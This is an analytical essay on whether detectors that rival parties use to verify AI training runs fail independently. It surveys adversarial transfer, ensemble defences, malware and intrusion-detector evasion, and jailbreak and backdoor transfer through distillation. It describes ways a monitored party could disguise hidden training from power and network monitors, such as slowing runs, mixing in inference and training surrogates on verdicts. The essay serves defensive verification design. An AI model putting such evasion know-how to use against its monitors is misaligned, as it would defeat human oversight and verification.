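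Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented ADP and twelve other published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). ADP's original evaluation had used attacks of only ten steps, which stopped before finding the best alteration. In that evaluation, Pang and colleagues reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a common attack that changes each pixel by up to 2.6 brightness levels. *TRS* reports that ADP, trained in the same way, was 9% accurate after 50 steps of the attack and 3% accurate after 1,000. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from the original 83% to 4.5% and then to 1.6%.

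A more recent defence failed in a similar way. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combined predictions from several layers of one network, which received noisy copies of each image at several resolutions. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) showed that the noise and the method of combining predictions had hidden the useful gradients from standard attacks. Attacks adapted to the defence cut its accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. This failure is weaker evidence against ensembles of separate models, because all the members of this ensemble belonged to one network, but it shows how easily a defence can seem strong when standard attacks can't find useful gradients.

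This is a particular danger for methods that alter gradients. If training makes the gradients misleading, an ordinary attack will fail and its designer may wrongly conclude that the models are robust. The cosine penalty's 56% accuracy against a single-step attack overstated its robustness in this way.

### What survives

Defenders can reply that some of the gain is real. *TRS* reports how the four methods held up on CIFAR-10 as the attack ran for longer, with full access to the ensemble:

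| Training | Accuracy after 50 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000 steps, alteration twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 8.3% | 7.8% | 0.3% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 35.7% | 8.8% |
| TRS | 50.5% | 50.2% | 14.5% |

The reply therefore holds for DVERGE and TRS, whose accuracy hardly changed with the extra steps, but not for ADP. GAL falls in between, because it gave almost no protection against an attacker with full access but a good deal against one who used ordinary surrogates. Its value would depend on the Verifier keeping its detectors secret.

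Even TRS resisted only the kind of attack it was designed to resist, which makes small changes to many pixels. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.1% at the strongest tested setting of an attack that can concentrate its changes in a few pixels. A Prover can rearrange a training program in any way that keeps it working, so it need not spread small changes across the whole power trace.

Newer methods combine diversity with adversarial training. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) proposed collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), in which each network gives more weight to examples on which the other two disagree. The ensemble is close to changing its prediction on those examples, so one more correct network can determine the ensemble's prediction. They tested CEAT and earlier methods, all combined with adversarial training, against AutoAttack, a standard set of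 strong attacks. With changes of up to 8 brightness levels, GAL kept 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, ADP 36%, TRS 39%, DVERGE 44% and CEAT 52%. CEAT's accuracy on unaltered photographs was 86%. An attacker with full access could still fool the best ensemble on about half of all photographs.

It is unclear how much of this comes from diversity. *TRS* compared adversarial training alone with adversarial training plus its own method, counting only photographs that the ensemble had originally classified correctly. Adding the method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.4% to 90.7% against a weaker attack, and from 76.1% to 76.6% against a stronger one. It made a larger difference on handwritten digits when attacks were much larger than those used in training. Accuracy against the largest transferred attack was 8% with adversarial training alone and 98.5% with both. That could matter in verification,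 because the Prover's disguises may be more drastic than those the Verifier was trained on.

### Rivals cannot easily train together

Nearly all these methods assume that one team trains every member of the ensemble. The penalties depend on comparing the members during training, so rival parties could use them only by sharing information about their detectors.

| Method | What each party would have to show the others |
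|---|---|
| ADP | Its detector's probabilities for wrong answers on the training examples |
| GAL and TRS | Its detector's gradients on the training examples |
| DVERGE | Examples altered to mislead its detector |
| LOTOS | The most sensitive directions in each layer, from a detector with matching layers |
| CEAT | Its detector's confidence in the right answer, and enough access to attack the ensemble as a whole |

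Any of this would help an attacker, and DVERGE's altered examples are nearly ready-made inputs for evading a detector. The attacker may also be one of the parties building the detectors. In Cankaya's design, the Prover trusts one of the three computing clusters in the sealed room and might supply the detector that runs on it. If the parties trained all three detectors together, the Prover would learn much of what it needed to defeat the other two.

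The parties could instead run the joint training on secure hardware that gave each party only its own detector. They would then all depend on the same chips and training program. A bug or hidden sabotage in that program could give every detector the same blind spot.

Separate builders could still use adversarial training and smoothness, which account for most of the gains in the tests on photographs and don't require access to anyone else's detector. But if Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny is right, the attacks that still get through would more often fool several detectors.

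The parties could also agree in advance to train their detectors on different data or features. Splitting one collection of power traces at random would probably achieve little, since Szegedy and colleagues found considerable transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the same image set. Splitting the features would be better. One party might use only the timing of the dips in power, and another only the shape of the trace between dips. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues showed with their altered digits that two models relying on different features can have different weaknesses. Each detector would probably be less accurate than one that used every feature, and a Prover that knew the split would know which features to disguise for each detector.

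Drawing lots in private would hide the division, but some parties might draw the same group of features. If three parties each drew one of ten groups at random, all three would get different groups 72% of the time.

The parties could also test for diversity after training. Each party could train 20 detectors on its own and submit them to a sealed computer, which would run them all on the same disguised workloads. The computer would select one detector from each party, looking for the trio with the fewest shared misses. It should report only which detectors it selected, because a Prover could use the individual verdicts to train a surrogate. The parties could keep the unused detectors in reserve and switch to them between inspections, much as Hsu and colleagues propose for models under attack.

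Reserves carry a risk for the Prover too. Hsu and colleagues found that an outsider could reconstruct more of the training data from a larger set of trees, especially a diverse one. If the Verifiers had trained their detectors on traces from the Prover's data centre, leaked detectors might reveal details of the Prover's work.

Choosing the trio with the best test score would also make it look better than it is. Twenty candidates from each of three parties make 8,000 possible trios. Suppose every trio has a true shared-miss rate of 1%, or about 10 disguises in a test of 1,000. The best-scoring trio might show one shared miss or none by luck alone. The parties would need fresh disguises to measure the chosen trio. Some would need to be prepared against all three detectors at once, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found that separate tests made a combined defence look stronger than it was.

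## The view that independence comes from measuring different things

On this view, a Verifier gains more from a second kind of measurement than from a second model, because methods for training diverse detectors leave all of them with the same input. If that input is a power trace, a Prover that reshapes the trace changes the evidence for every detector. A detector that uses data from the network links between chips would be unaffected by a change that alters only the power draw. To fool both detectors, the Prover would have to alter both the power trace and the network trace of the same training run.

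*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) uses the internet's 13 root servers, which help computers look up web addresses, to show when duplication helps. If each server has its own well-chosen password, breaking into all of them takes about 13 times the work of breaking into one. If they all run software with the same back door, breaking into the rest takes little extra work. Similarly, if detectors share a blind spot, an attacker who uses it to evade one can evade the others with little extra work.

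Designers who know how each detector works can choose detectors with different weak points, which Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity. They think it suits intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, because the cues a detector uses suggest which attacks it will miss. To compare pairs of detectors, they sort attacks into types:

P(both miss) = sum over types of: share of attacks of that type × (A's miss rate on it × B's miss rate on it + covariance within the type)

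If at least one detector has a nearly constant miss rate within each type, the covariance term vanishes, and testing each detector separately on each type is enough. Suppose a Prover has three types of disguise, all equally common, and the covariance within each is zero:

| Disguise | Power detector misses | Network detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshape the power draw | 60% | 5% | 3% |
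| Pad the network traffic | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Slow the whole run | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Average | 38% | 38% | 10% |

Independent detectors would both miss the same attack 15% of the time, so this pair does better on average. But a Prover that can choose its attack will slow the whole run and get past both detectors 25% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini urge testers to report results by type of attack, since attackers control the mixture. If the covariance is unknown, we can guarantee only that the pair misses no more of each type than the better detector does, which is 50% for slowed runs.

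### Changing numbers and changing programs

The gradient-alignment formula seems to support this view. If we combine the power and network measurements into one long list, each detector uses only its own type of measurement, so their gradients are perpendicular. A small step that fools one detector has no effect on the other.

However, the calculation assumes that an attacker can change each measurement separately, as with the pixels of an image. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish between editing the numbers a detector computes from an object and producing a real object that yields those numbers. For software, there is usually no way to work backwards from the numbers to a program. The altered program must also still work, look plausible to a human inspector, and survive automatic cleaning, such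 as the removal of unused code.

These constraints cause side effects. For example, to add a function call, an attacker may also have to add code that prepares its inputs, and that code changes other numbers the detector uses. The side effects don't follow any particular direction of the gradient, so they can make the detector easier or harder to fool.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a working disguise can exist only if some permitted change to the numbers would fool the detector. Such a change guarantees a disguise only if the attacker can also produce any permitted set of numbers. An attacker can do this with digital images, where each pixel can be set independently. For a training program, an evasive set of numbers shows only that a disguise might be possible. A transfer rate measured on images is therefore some evidence of whether two models share a weakness, but little evidence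 of whether a working program could exploit it. Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, likewise note that attacks on images face fewer constraints than attacks on network traffic, which has to remain valid.

Evasion is still possible under these constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues trained DREBIN, the Android malware detector, and a hardened version of it on part of a collection of 170,000 apps. To disguise a malicious app, they copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into it, behind conditions that are never true. Every app they generated evaded the detector, and making one took a few minutes on average. The success rate leaves out apps on which their tools crashed, and the attacker knew everything about the detector. But the disguised apps installed and started on an emulated phone, whereas earlier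 tests on DREBIN data, such as those of Demontis and colleagues, had altered only lists of features.

The same experiment shows how a second measurement could help. DREBIN examines an app's files, which contain the copied code even though that code never runs. A detector that recorded the processor's activity while the app ran would have received almost the same data as before the disguise, so the attacker would have needed a different way to fool it.

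### Different training data

Separate parties might hope to get independent failures more easily by training on different data. Patil, Pathak and colleagues (2026) tested this on intrusion detectors with two public collections of network traffic, CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. They trained a random forest and an XGBoost model (another way of combining many decision trees) on each collection. They then altered attacks until the attacks fooled one model, and tried them on the others. The altered attacks transferred 89% to 100% of the time between models trained on the same collection, and 5% to 44% of the time between models trained on different collections, even though the comparison used only ten features that both collections share.

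Patil and colleagues conclude that differences between datasets are a natural obstacle to transfer. But intrusion detectors often perform badly on traffic from unfamiliar networks, which could also lower the transfer rate. A detector that flags almost everything from another network will catch disguised attacks from that network, so the transfer rate will be low, but it will also flag ordinary traffic. To tell useful diversity from poor generalisation, one would need each detector's error rates on unaltered traffic from the other network. Patil and colleagues found that the two datasets are largely separate even when described by the same ten features, which fits poor generalisation at least as well as diversity.

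The distinction is decisive for a Verifier because all its detectors have to judge the same data centre. A detector trained on traces from elsewhere may miss different disguises from the other detectors only because it is unfamiliar with the Prover's chips, and it will then also misjudge honest work. If the parties fix this by training every detector on examples from the site, they recreate the conditions in which Patil and colleagues found at least 89% transfer.

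That figure may be unusually high, since both kinds of model were built from decision trees. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used a neural network as the surrogate for eight kinds of attack and tested the results on fifteen detectors, using one dataset of traffic merged from several sources. The altered attacks passed as normal traffic 41% of the time on average. An ensemble trained to recognise altered traffic as its own category reduced this to 3%, although it might do worse against an unfamiliar kind of alteration. Both studies altered summary statistics of network traffic, so they don't establish that a working attack could produce those values.

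### Different knowledge of the same evidence

Antivirus programs are harder to reconcile with the view that measurements matter most, because they can fail quite differently while examining the same file. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) used 1,599 pieces of malware that decoy computers had collected over 178 days in 2008. They had 32 antivirus engines, which compare files with known signatures, scan every sample on up to 30 different days. They excluded the six worst engines, each of which missed the malware in more than 10% of its scans, and calculated how every combination of the other 26 would have performed if an alarm from any one engine counted as a detection.

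| Engines in the combination | Combinations that missed nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 15 | 100% |

No sample got past more than 14 engines on the same day. The engines also differed in how quickly they began detecting new malware. A computer running several engines is exposed only until the fastest company adds a signature, so updating detectors on different schedules has some value of its own.

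The data have several limits. Bishop and colleagues had only malware samples, so they could not measure false alarms. Some malware rewrites itself each time it spreads, so the 1,599 samples probably include many near-copies. The scanning service also passed samples on to all the antivirus companies, which would make their lists more alike over time.

Some samples were hard for nearly every engine. In *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), the same team calculated each sample's difficulty, the share of scans that missed it. For the ten best engines, difficulty was practically zero for at least three quarters of the samples, but they missed the hardest ones in at least half of scans. Some samples were about as hard for the ten best engines as for all 32. This is the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. A Prover would look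 for the equivalent of those hardest samples.

Checks can also differ in how they reach a verdict. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared a set of hand-written rules, which look for patterns in the text of an action, with four language models. All of them judged whether an AI agent's proposed action should go ahead. On 560 actions that should have been blocked, the median correlation between the rules' misses and a language model's misses was 0.014, compared with 0.430 between two language models. These figures count referring an action to a human as a miss.

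If the same correlations held for detectors that each miss 5% of violations, about 1 violation in 316 would get past both a set of rules and a model, while about 1 in 44 would get past two models. A likely reason for the difference is that rules fail when an action is worded in a way their writers did not foresee, whereas a language model fails when it misjudges what the action would do.

Yang's data showed no clear correlation between the rules' failures and the models' failures, but this does not establish that they fail independently. The actions also came from a fixed collection, and nobody adapted them to beat the checks. Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The Verifier would then be relying on the language model alone. Rules therefore seem most useful if the Prover can't see them, or if they describe something it can't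 avoid doing.

### Different measurements of one program

The closest test of the argument involves malware detectors that monitor the processor. In *RHMD*, Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues (2017) ran 3,000 malicious and 554 ordinary Windows programs and built detectors from three kinds of data: the mix of instructions, the distances between successive memory addresses, and the processor's counts of events such as jumps taken.

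A single detector was easy to beat. The attacker had a machine with a similar detector, recorded its verdicts on many programs and used those verdicts to train a replica. For detectors based on logistic regression, the replica gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time. The attacker then used the replica to choose harmless instructions and inserted them throughout the malware. One extra instruction in each block of code was enough to hide most malware and slowed it by about 10%. Randomly chosen instructions didn't help. Neural networks were slightly harder to fool, but two extra instructions per block still worked 80% of the time.

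A neural network retrained on the disguised malware caught the old disguises, but the attacker could copy the network and evade it again. After seven generations, the network could no longer separate malware from ordinary programs.

Khasawneh and colleagues then built a system that switches among detectors at random. The largest version had six, combining the three kinds of data with two recording lengths. An attacker could no longer make an accurate replica of the system, and malware modified using an inaccurate one was still detected. Protection improved as they added more kinds of data and recording lengths. However, the system's accuracy on ordinary malware equalled the average of its detectors' accuracies, which is lower than that of the best detector.

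This is good evidence that a change aimed at one measurement often fails against others. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who targets them all, because the experiments used inserted instructions chosen to change the instruction mix. Khasawneh and colleagues describe how an attacker could alternate between changes aimed at different measurements, but they did not test this attack.

A Verifier could run all its detectors at every check, which is usually better than choosing one at random. Suppose a disguise always fools one of three detectors, and each of the others misses it 5% of the time. A random choice misses the disguise 37% of the time, while running all three misses it 0.25% of the time if the other two fail independently. Random choice can still be useful when checks use a lot of resources or reveal information to the Prover. Because the Verifier chooses again at each check,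 it has only a 1 in 59,049 chance of picking the fooled detector ten times in a row, even if the disguise fools that detector every time.

The detectors need not be used equally often. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) describes later work that treats switching between detectors as a game between defender and attacker and calculates how often to use each one. The optimised system caught more than 45% of the malware, and more than 30% of the disguised malware, that the original had missed. The work assumed that the attacker didn't know exactly how the system was built.

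### One cause behind several signals

Different measurements of a training run still all depend on the program, which the Prover controls. Littlewood and Strigini warn that any influence two detectors share tends to correlate their failures. Heavy traffic, for instance, could affect both of two intrusion detectors, even if they run on separate computers and look for different things. They suggest treating attacks under heavy and light traffic as separate types and testing the detectors on both.

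The gradient calculation can be repeated for the things a Prover actually controls. The effect of a program change on a detector is:

sum over measurements of: effect of the change on the measurement × detector's sensitivity to that measurement

Suppose the Prover can adjust how much genuine inference it mixes in with the training and when the optimizer updates happen. Mixing in inference makes both the power draw and the network traffic look less suspicious, while changing the timing of the updates affects only the power draw. With respect to these two settings, the power detector might have gradient (3, 4) and the network detector (4, 0). The cosine between these gradients is 0.6, even though the detectors share no measurements.

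A step of length 0.5 along the power detector's gradient is (0.3, 0.4). If the Prover takes this step, the power detector's loss rises by 2.5 and the network detector's by 1.2. If a rise of 1 is enough to change either verdict, a disguise prepared only against the power detector fools both detectors.

Khasawneh and colleagues acknowledge an extreme version of this problem, in which an attacker runs an ordinary program and carries out one malicious instruction for every thousand or million normal ones. Every measurement would then look normal, and they concede that no detector of abnormal behaviour could catch the attack. They reply that much malware would lose its value if it ran that slowly. A program that sends spam, for example, earns less the more slowly it runs.

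The reply carries over to AI only in part. A four-month training run would take more than three years if it used only a tenth of the chips' time. In a race between rival states, that delay could defeat the purpose of cheating. But with half the chips' time, the run would take eight months, which a government might accept. The Prover can also sell the answers produced during the time given to inference, while malware gets no such benefit from the normal instructions it hides among.

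A Verifier can respond by choosing measurements against which the same disguise doesn't help. Slowing a run makes each short recording look more innocent, but it doesn't reduce the total computation the run needs. If the Verifier compares total chip time over several months with the work the Prover declared, the hidden training still shows up as chip time that the declared work doesn't account for. A longer run also gives the staff who operate it more time to report it.

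The comparison of chip time helps more when it is more accurate. At a site with 100,000 chips, if a Verifier allows 5% of chip time to go unexplained, a hidden run could use the equivalent of 5,000 chips working full time.

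## Whether common methods and common ancestry make models fail alike

Detectors that use different measurements can still resemble one another if their builders follow the same recipe or start from the same public model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even apparently independent models may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Parties worried about evasion would probably all use adversarial training to harden their detectors, and parties that want AI auditors would have few strong language models to choose from.

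### Telling transfer from general damage

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested whether hardening image classifiers makes them more alike. The study first had to address a flaw in how transfer is usually measured. Most tests let the attacker change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, which can spoil a picture so badly that many networks misread it even if they share no particular weakness.

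The researchers used four controls. In their main test, they limited changes to 4 levels. In another, they required the attack to produce one particular wrong label, which general damage to an image rarely does. They also compared ordinary and hardened versions of the same network design to see whether similar design alone explains transfer. They used only photographs that every network had labeled correctly before the attack.

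The controls made a large difference. OPS, the strongest attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, fooled three unseen ordinary networks 71.9% of the time at 16 levels and 14.3% at 4 levels. When it had to produce a chosen label at 16 levels, its success rate was 11.7%, and none of the six other attacks exceeded 1.6%.

A Prover's disguise succeeds if every detector outputs "inference", whether the disguise exploits a shared weakness or just spoils the evidence. The small-change tests are therefore better for finding out whether models are alike, but they may understate what a Prover could achieve.

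### What hardened classifiers have in common

The researchers compared four ordinary classifiers with hardened versions of the same four designs. For each pixel, they recorded whether brightening it would noticeably raise a classifier's loss (+1), noticeably lower it (−1) or do neither (0). They then calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of these maps. It was consistently positive when both classifiers were hardened, even if their designs differed, and near zero when at least one was ordinary.

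Hardened classifiers are difficult to fool by any means, so a low transfer rate between them doesn't prove that they have different weaknesses. The researchers therefore also calculated a normalised rate:

normalised transfer rate = transfer rate ÷ success rate of a direct attack on the target

For example, a basic attack prepared on one hardened network fooled another 13.6% of the time, and a direct attack on the second succeeded 42% of the time, so the normalised rate is 13.6/42, or 32%. Across all pairs of hardened networks, the plain rate averaged 5.8% and the normalised rate ranged from 10% to 32%. The same attack, prepared on an ordinary network, fooled other ordinary networks 2.8% of the time, although such networks have almost no defence against a direct attack.

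Sharing a design mattered less than sharing the same kind of training. Alterations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the hardened ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and alterations made on the hardened model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

The pattern also held for systems that answer questions about pictures. Attacks prepared on an ordinary image-processing component almost never worked on a hardened one. Attacks prepared on one hardened component worked on another 6% to 12% of the time, close to the 13% to 14% success rate of direct attacks. All these systems used the same language model, which may have helped the attacks transfer.

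A pair with a high normalised rate doesn't necessarily fail together often. The attack in the example gets past both hardened networks at most 13.6% of the time.

*Defense That Attacks* reports a larger effect. Its researchers adversarially trained 36 network designs, then prepared attacks on eight networks and tried them on sixteen larger ones. Lower accuracy here means that attacks transferred better:

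| Attack prepared on | Accuracy of hardened targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened networks | 13% | 27% |
| Ordinary networks | 48% | 33% |

These figures come from the 16-level test that *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* criticises. The hardened networks had trained against changes of only 2 levels, and they misread between 28% and 50% of unaltered photographs. The absolute accuracies are therefore weak evidence about shared weakness. Comparisons within each column are more informative because the targets are the same. They show that hardened surrogates produced much more effective attacks on hardened targets.

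The researchers suggest an explanation based on which features a network uses. In a picture of an ostrich, the hardened version of one network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and background. Many textures might identify an ostrich, and different networks can use different ones. There are fewer ways to recognise its body, so an attack that disrupts the body should affect more networks.

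Some evidence conflicts with this. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that attacks transferred less between two adversarially trained networks than between ordinarily trained ones. That could be because adversarially trained networks are harder to fool in general, which is the problem the normalised rate addresses. But the paper also found that adversarial training made the gradients of two designs less correlated, which is hard to reconcile with the newer sensitivity maps.

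Studies of the networks' internals also give mixed results. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that adversarially trained networks of different designs came to ignore many of the same changes to an image. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) found that the internal representations of hardened networks became more similar on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but not consistently on two smaller collections. On ordinary photographs, hardened networks agreed less about the label as they became more robust.

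Klabunde and colleagues then altered images so that they contained mainly the patterns that one network relied on. The more robust the networks were, the more they agreed on these images. The networks seem to pick up similar patterns but turn them into labels differently. Retraining only the final layer brought their answers closer together. A Verifier therefore shouldn't assume that two detectors have different weaknesses just because they disagree about some honest workloads.

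### Defences that clean the evidence first

Another way to harden a classifier is to first pass each image through a purifier, which blurs, compresses or redraws it to remove an attacker's changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested eight purifiers, including diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then remove it with a trained model. An attack designed without accounting for the purifiers succeeded only 16% of the time on average.

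The researchers then prepared attacks on a simplified diffusion purifier. With changes of at most 4 levels, the attacks got past the eight purifiers between 58% and 96% of the time, with an average of 79.5%. The researchers' reported average of 80.4% also includes a classifier with no purifier.

However, every purifier passed its output to the same ordinary ResNet-50, so the attacker already knew the final classifier. The researchers reply that sharing a classifier isn't enough to make attacks transfer. Attacks prepared on a simple blurring filter succeeded only 7% to 13% of the time against four of the five diffusion purifiers. This is good evidence that the choice of purifier matters, but it doesn't show what would happen if each purifier fed a different classifier. Attacks would probably transfer much less often in that case, since small alterations rarely transfer between ordinary classifiers.

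The same arrangement could arise in verification if several parties cleaned their power or network records in different ways and then sent them all to one AI auditor.

### How many attacks it takes to beat a pool

Transfer rates describe pairs of models. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure for a whole pool:

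systemic adversarial robustness = fewest distinct attacks that together beat a chosen share of the pool ÷ number of models in the pool

An attack set beats a model if at least one attack in the set fools it. Suppose a Prover has four disguises to use against five verifiers:

| Disguise | Verifiers it fools |
|---|---|
| Spread out the optimizer updates | A, B, C |
| Mix in genuine inference | B, C, D |
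| Slow the whole run | D, E |
| Pad the network traffic | E |

Finding the smallest set of attacks is slow for large pools, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy method. It picks an attack that fools as many models as possible, removes those models, and repeats the search on the rest. Here it could first pick spreading out the updates, which fools A, B and C, and then slowing the run, which fools D and E. Two disguises beat all five verifiers, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4. One disguise is enough to beat 60% of the pool, so the score for that target is 0.2. For the whole pool, five identical verifiers would score 0.2, and five with no shared weakness would score 1.

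The greedy method can overestimate the score. Mixing in inference also fools three verifiers, but starting with it leaves A and E, which no single disguise fools. The method would then need three disguises and give a score of 0.6. The paper proves a limit on this error:

attacks found ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) × fewest attacks needed

Here τ is the number of models to beat. At each step, the attack found must fool at least α times as many of the remaining models as the best possible attack would. With τ = 5 and α = 1, the method uses at most 2.6 times the minimum number of attacks. In practice nobody knows α, so a pool of models may look diverse just because the researchers' attacks were weak.

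If all five verifiers watched the same training run and any flag started an inquiry, a disguise would work only if it fooled all five. None of the four disguises would do so, because at least two verifiers would catch each one. The score is more relevant when a Prover has several data centres, each watched by a different verifier. In the example, that Prover would need to develop two disguises instead of five.

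### Pools of digit classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on three pools of 20 classifiers for handwritten digits. Classifiers in the low-diversity pool shared one design and the same training data, and differed only in their random starting weights. The medium-diversity pool kept that design but varied the training sample, the distortions applied to the images and other training settings. The high-diversity pool also mixed several designs. Average accuracy was 98.0%, 98.3% and 99.2%, respectively.

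The high-diversity pool scored well above the other two when the attacker could change each pixel by 5% of the full range, and it stayed ahead against larger changes. This fits *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022), which compared 69 designs and found that models with different designs differed more than models with different starting weights or training settings.

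But the mixed pool was also mostly convolutional networks, while the other pools had none. If those networks were individually harder to fool, the score would rise even if the pool's weaknesses were no more varied. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that measures of agreement depend on the chosen baseline for independence and on which models and test items the researchers include.

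The next experiment gave the models a common teacher through distillation, in which a student model learns from another model's outputs. The researchers trained a teacher with 99.5% accuracy, had it label 240,000 further images of digits, and trained the 20 students from the high-diversity pool on the labelled images. Beating 85% of the pool then took substantially fewer distinct attacks, but the success rate of attacks on individual students barely changed, so testing each student separately would have missed the effect. However, the students now also shared these training images, which could have made them more alike regardless of the teacher.

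### Language models with a common teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues repeated the test on language models. They trained two pools on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and then on answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They attacked the models by adding short strings of text to 100 harmful requests, and counted how many different strings it took to get a harmful answer from every model in a pool.

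| Pool | Mean attacks needed, original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Six models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |

The total fall was 29% for the larger pool and 47% for the smaller one. The first teacher accounted for most of the fall in the larger pool and the second for most of it in the smaller pool, so neither was consistently worse. The original models already had a good deal in common, since beating half the models in the six-model pool took an average of only 1.2 attacks before any distillation.

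Part of the fall may come from models that stopped refusing harmful requests, rather than from shared weaknesses. A model that answers a harmful request without any attack counts as already beaten. Suppose six models each need a different attack, and further training makes two of them stop refusing. The number of attacks needed falls from six to four, even though the other four models still each need a different one. The six-model pool is especially hard to interpret because its original members had no safety training.

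A third pool, of ten small models, provides some evidence against this explanation. During distillation from DeepSeek-R1, systemic robustness at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. A stronger test would compare models distilled from one teacher with models each distilled from a different teacher, keeping the amount of further training the same.

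*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) gives more direct evidence that distillation passes on weaknesses. It compares 20 open models, using harmless prompts to measure how similar their internal representations are. Attacks that worked strongly on one model tended to work on similar models, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. The researchers then trained three student models on harmless answers from teachers in other model families. The students became more similar to their teachers, and attacks prepared on the students worked better on the teachers than they had before this training.

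A Prover could try the same with a secret detector's verdicts on lawful workloads. But Angell and colleagues worked with full written answers, which reveal much more than a one-word verdict.

Models can also inherit weaknesses when developers adapt a public model. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that attacks prepared on a public language model worked better on versions adapted from it than attacks prepared on unrelated models did. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) showed that student models can also acquire a backdoor that researchers had planted in the teacher model. If two rival governments each adapted the same open model into an AI auditor, an attack prepared on the original could work on both auditors, even if each government kept its changes secret. This shared weakness would add to the correlated errors that language models already make as judges.

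### Examples that nobody's training data contain

Common data can have the same effect as a common teacher. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors caused by the randomness of training from errors caused by the training sample. Retraining with new random settings can help with the first kind but not much with the second, because every model trained on the sample lacks the same information.

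Suppose 1% of the relevant workloads use an unusual disguise that a detector can recognise only if its training data include an example. With 300 randomly chosen records, the chance that none contains the disguise is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If three parties train on the same 300 records, there is a 4.9% chance that all three detectors lack an example of a type that makes up 1% of records. If each party collects its own 300 records, the chance falls to 0.049³, or about 1 in 8,500. Pooling those 900 records and training every detector on them would give the same chance (0.99⁹⁰⁰). The benefit therefore comes from having more independent examples.

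Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of a shared failure to γ requires multiplying the amount of data by a factor proportional to log(1/γ). Their result assumes that examples arrive at random. But a Prover who invents a new disguise can ensure that nobody has an example of it, however much data the parties collect.

### What hardening every verifier the same way would cost

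The tests in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* allow a rough comparison of ordinary and hardened classifiers. The figures below are average success rates against networks other than the surrogate:

| Attack | Between ordinary networks | Between hardened networks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, up to 4 levels | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| OPS, up to 4 levels | 14.3% | 5.9% |
| Basic, up to 16 levels | 6.2% | 37.2% |
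| OPS, up to 16 levels | 71.9% | 48.5% |

Hardening made the basic attack transfer better and OPS transfer worse, though the comparison is inexact because the figures for ordinary models come from one surrogate and those for hardened models from four. A state would presumably use the best attack it could find, so hardening would still protect the Verifier. But it would protect less than separate tests of each detector suggest, and an unsophisticated Prover could do better than it would without hardening.

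The researchers also conclude that an attacker can use a public hardened defence as a surrogate for private ones of the same kind. They add that switching among defences at random, as Khasawneh and colleagues did with malware detectors, gives less protection if the same input fools them all.

Each party could harden its detector in a different way. One could use adversarial training, another could clean its traces first, and a third could rely on fixed rules. This would be easier for rivals than diversity training, because they would need to agree only on who uses which method. But it may not work, because attacks might transfer from one family of defences to another, which *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* didn't test.

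The paper also leaves out detectors of altered inputs. It treats such a detector as an ordinary binary classifier, which isn't expected to create shared weaknesses the way hardening does. The same might be true of a workload detector that hasn't been hardened. Once its builders train it against disguises, the results for hardened classifiers become more relevant, although those results come from experiments on photographs.

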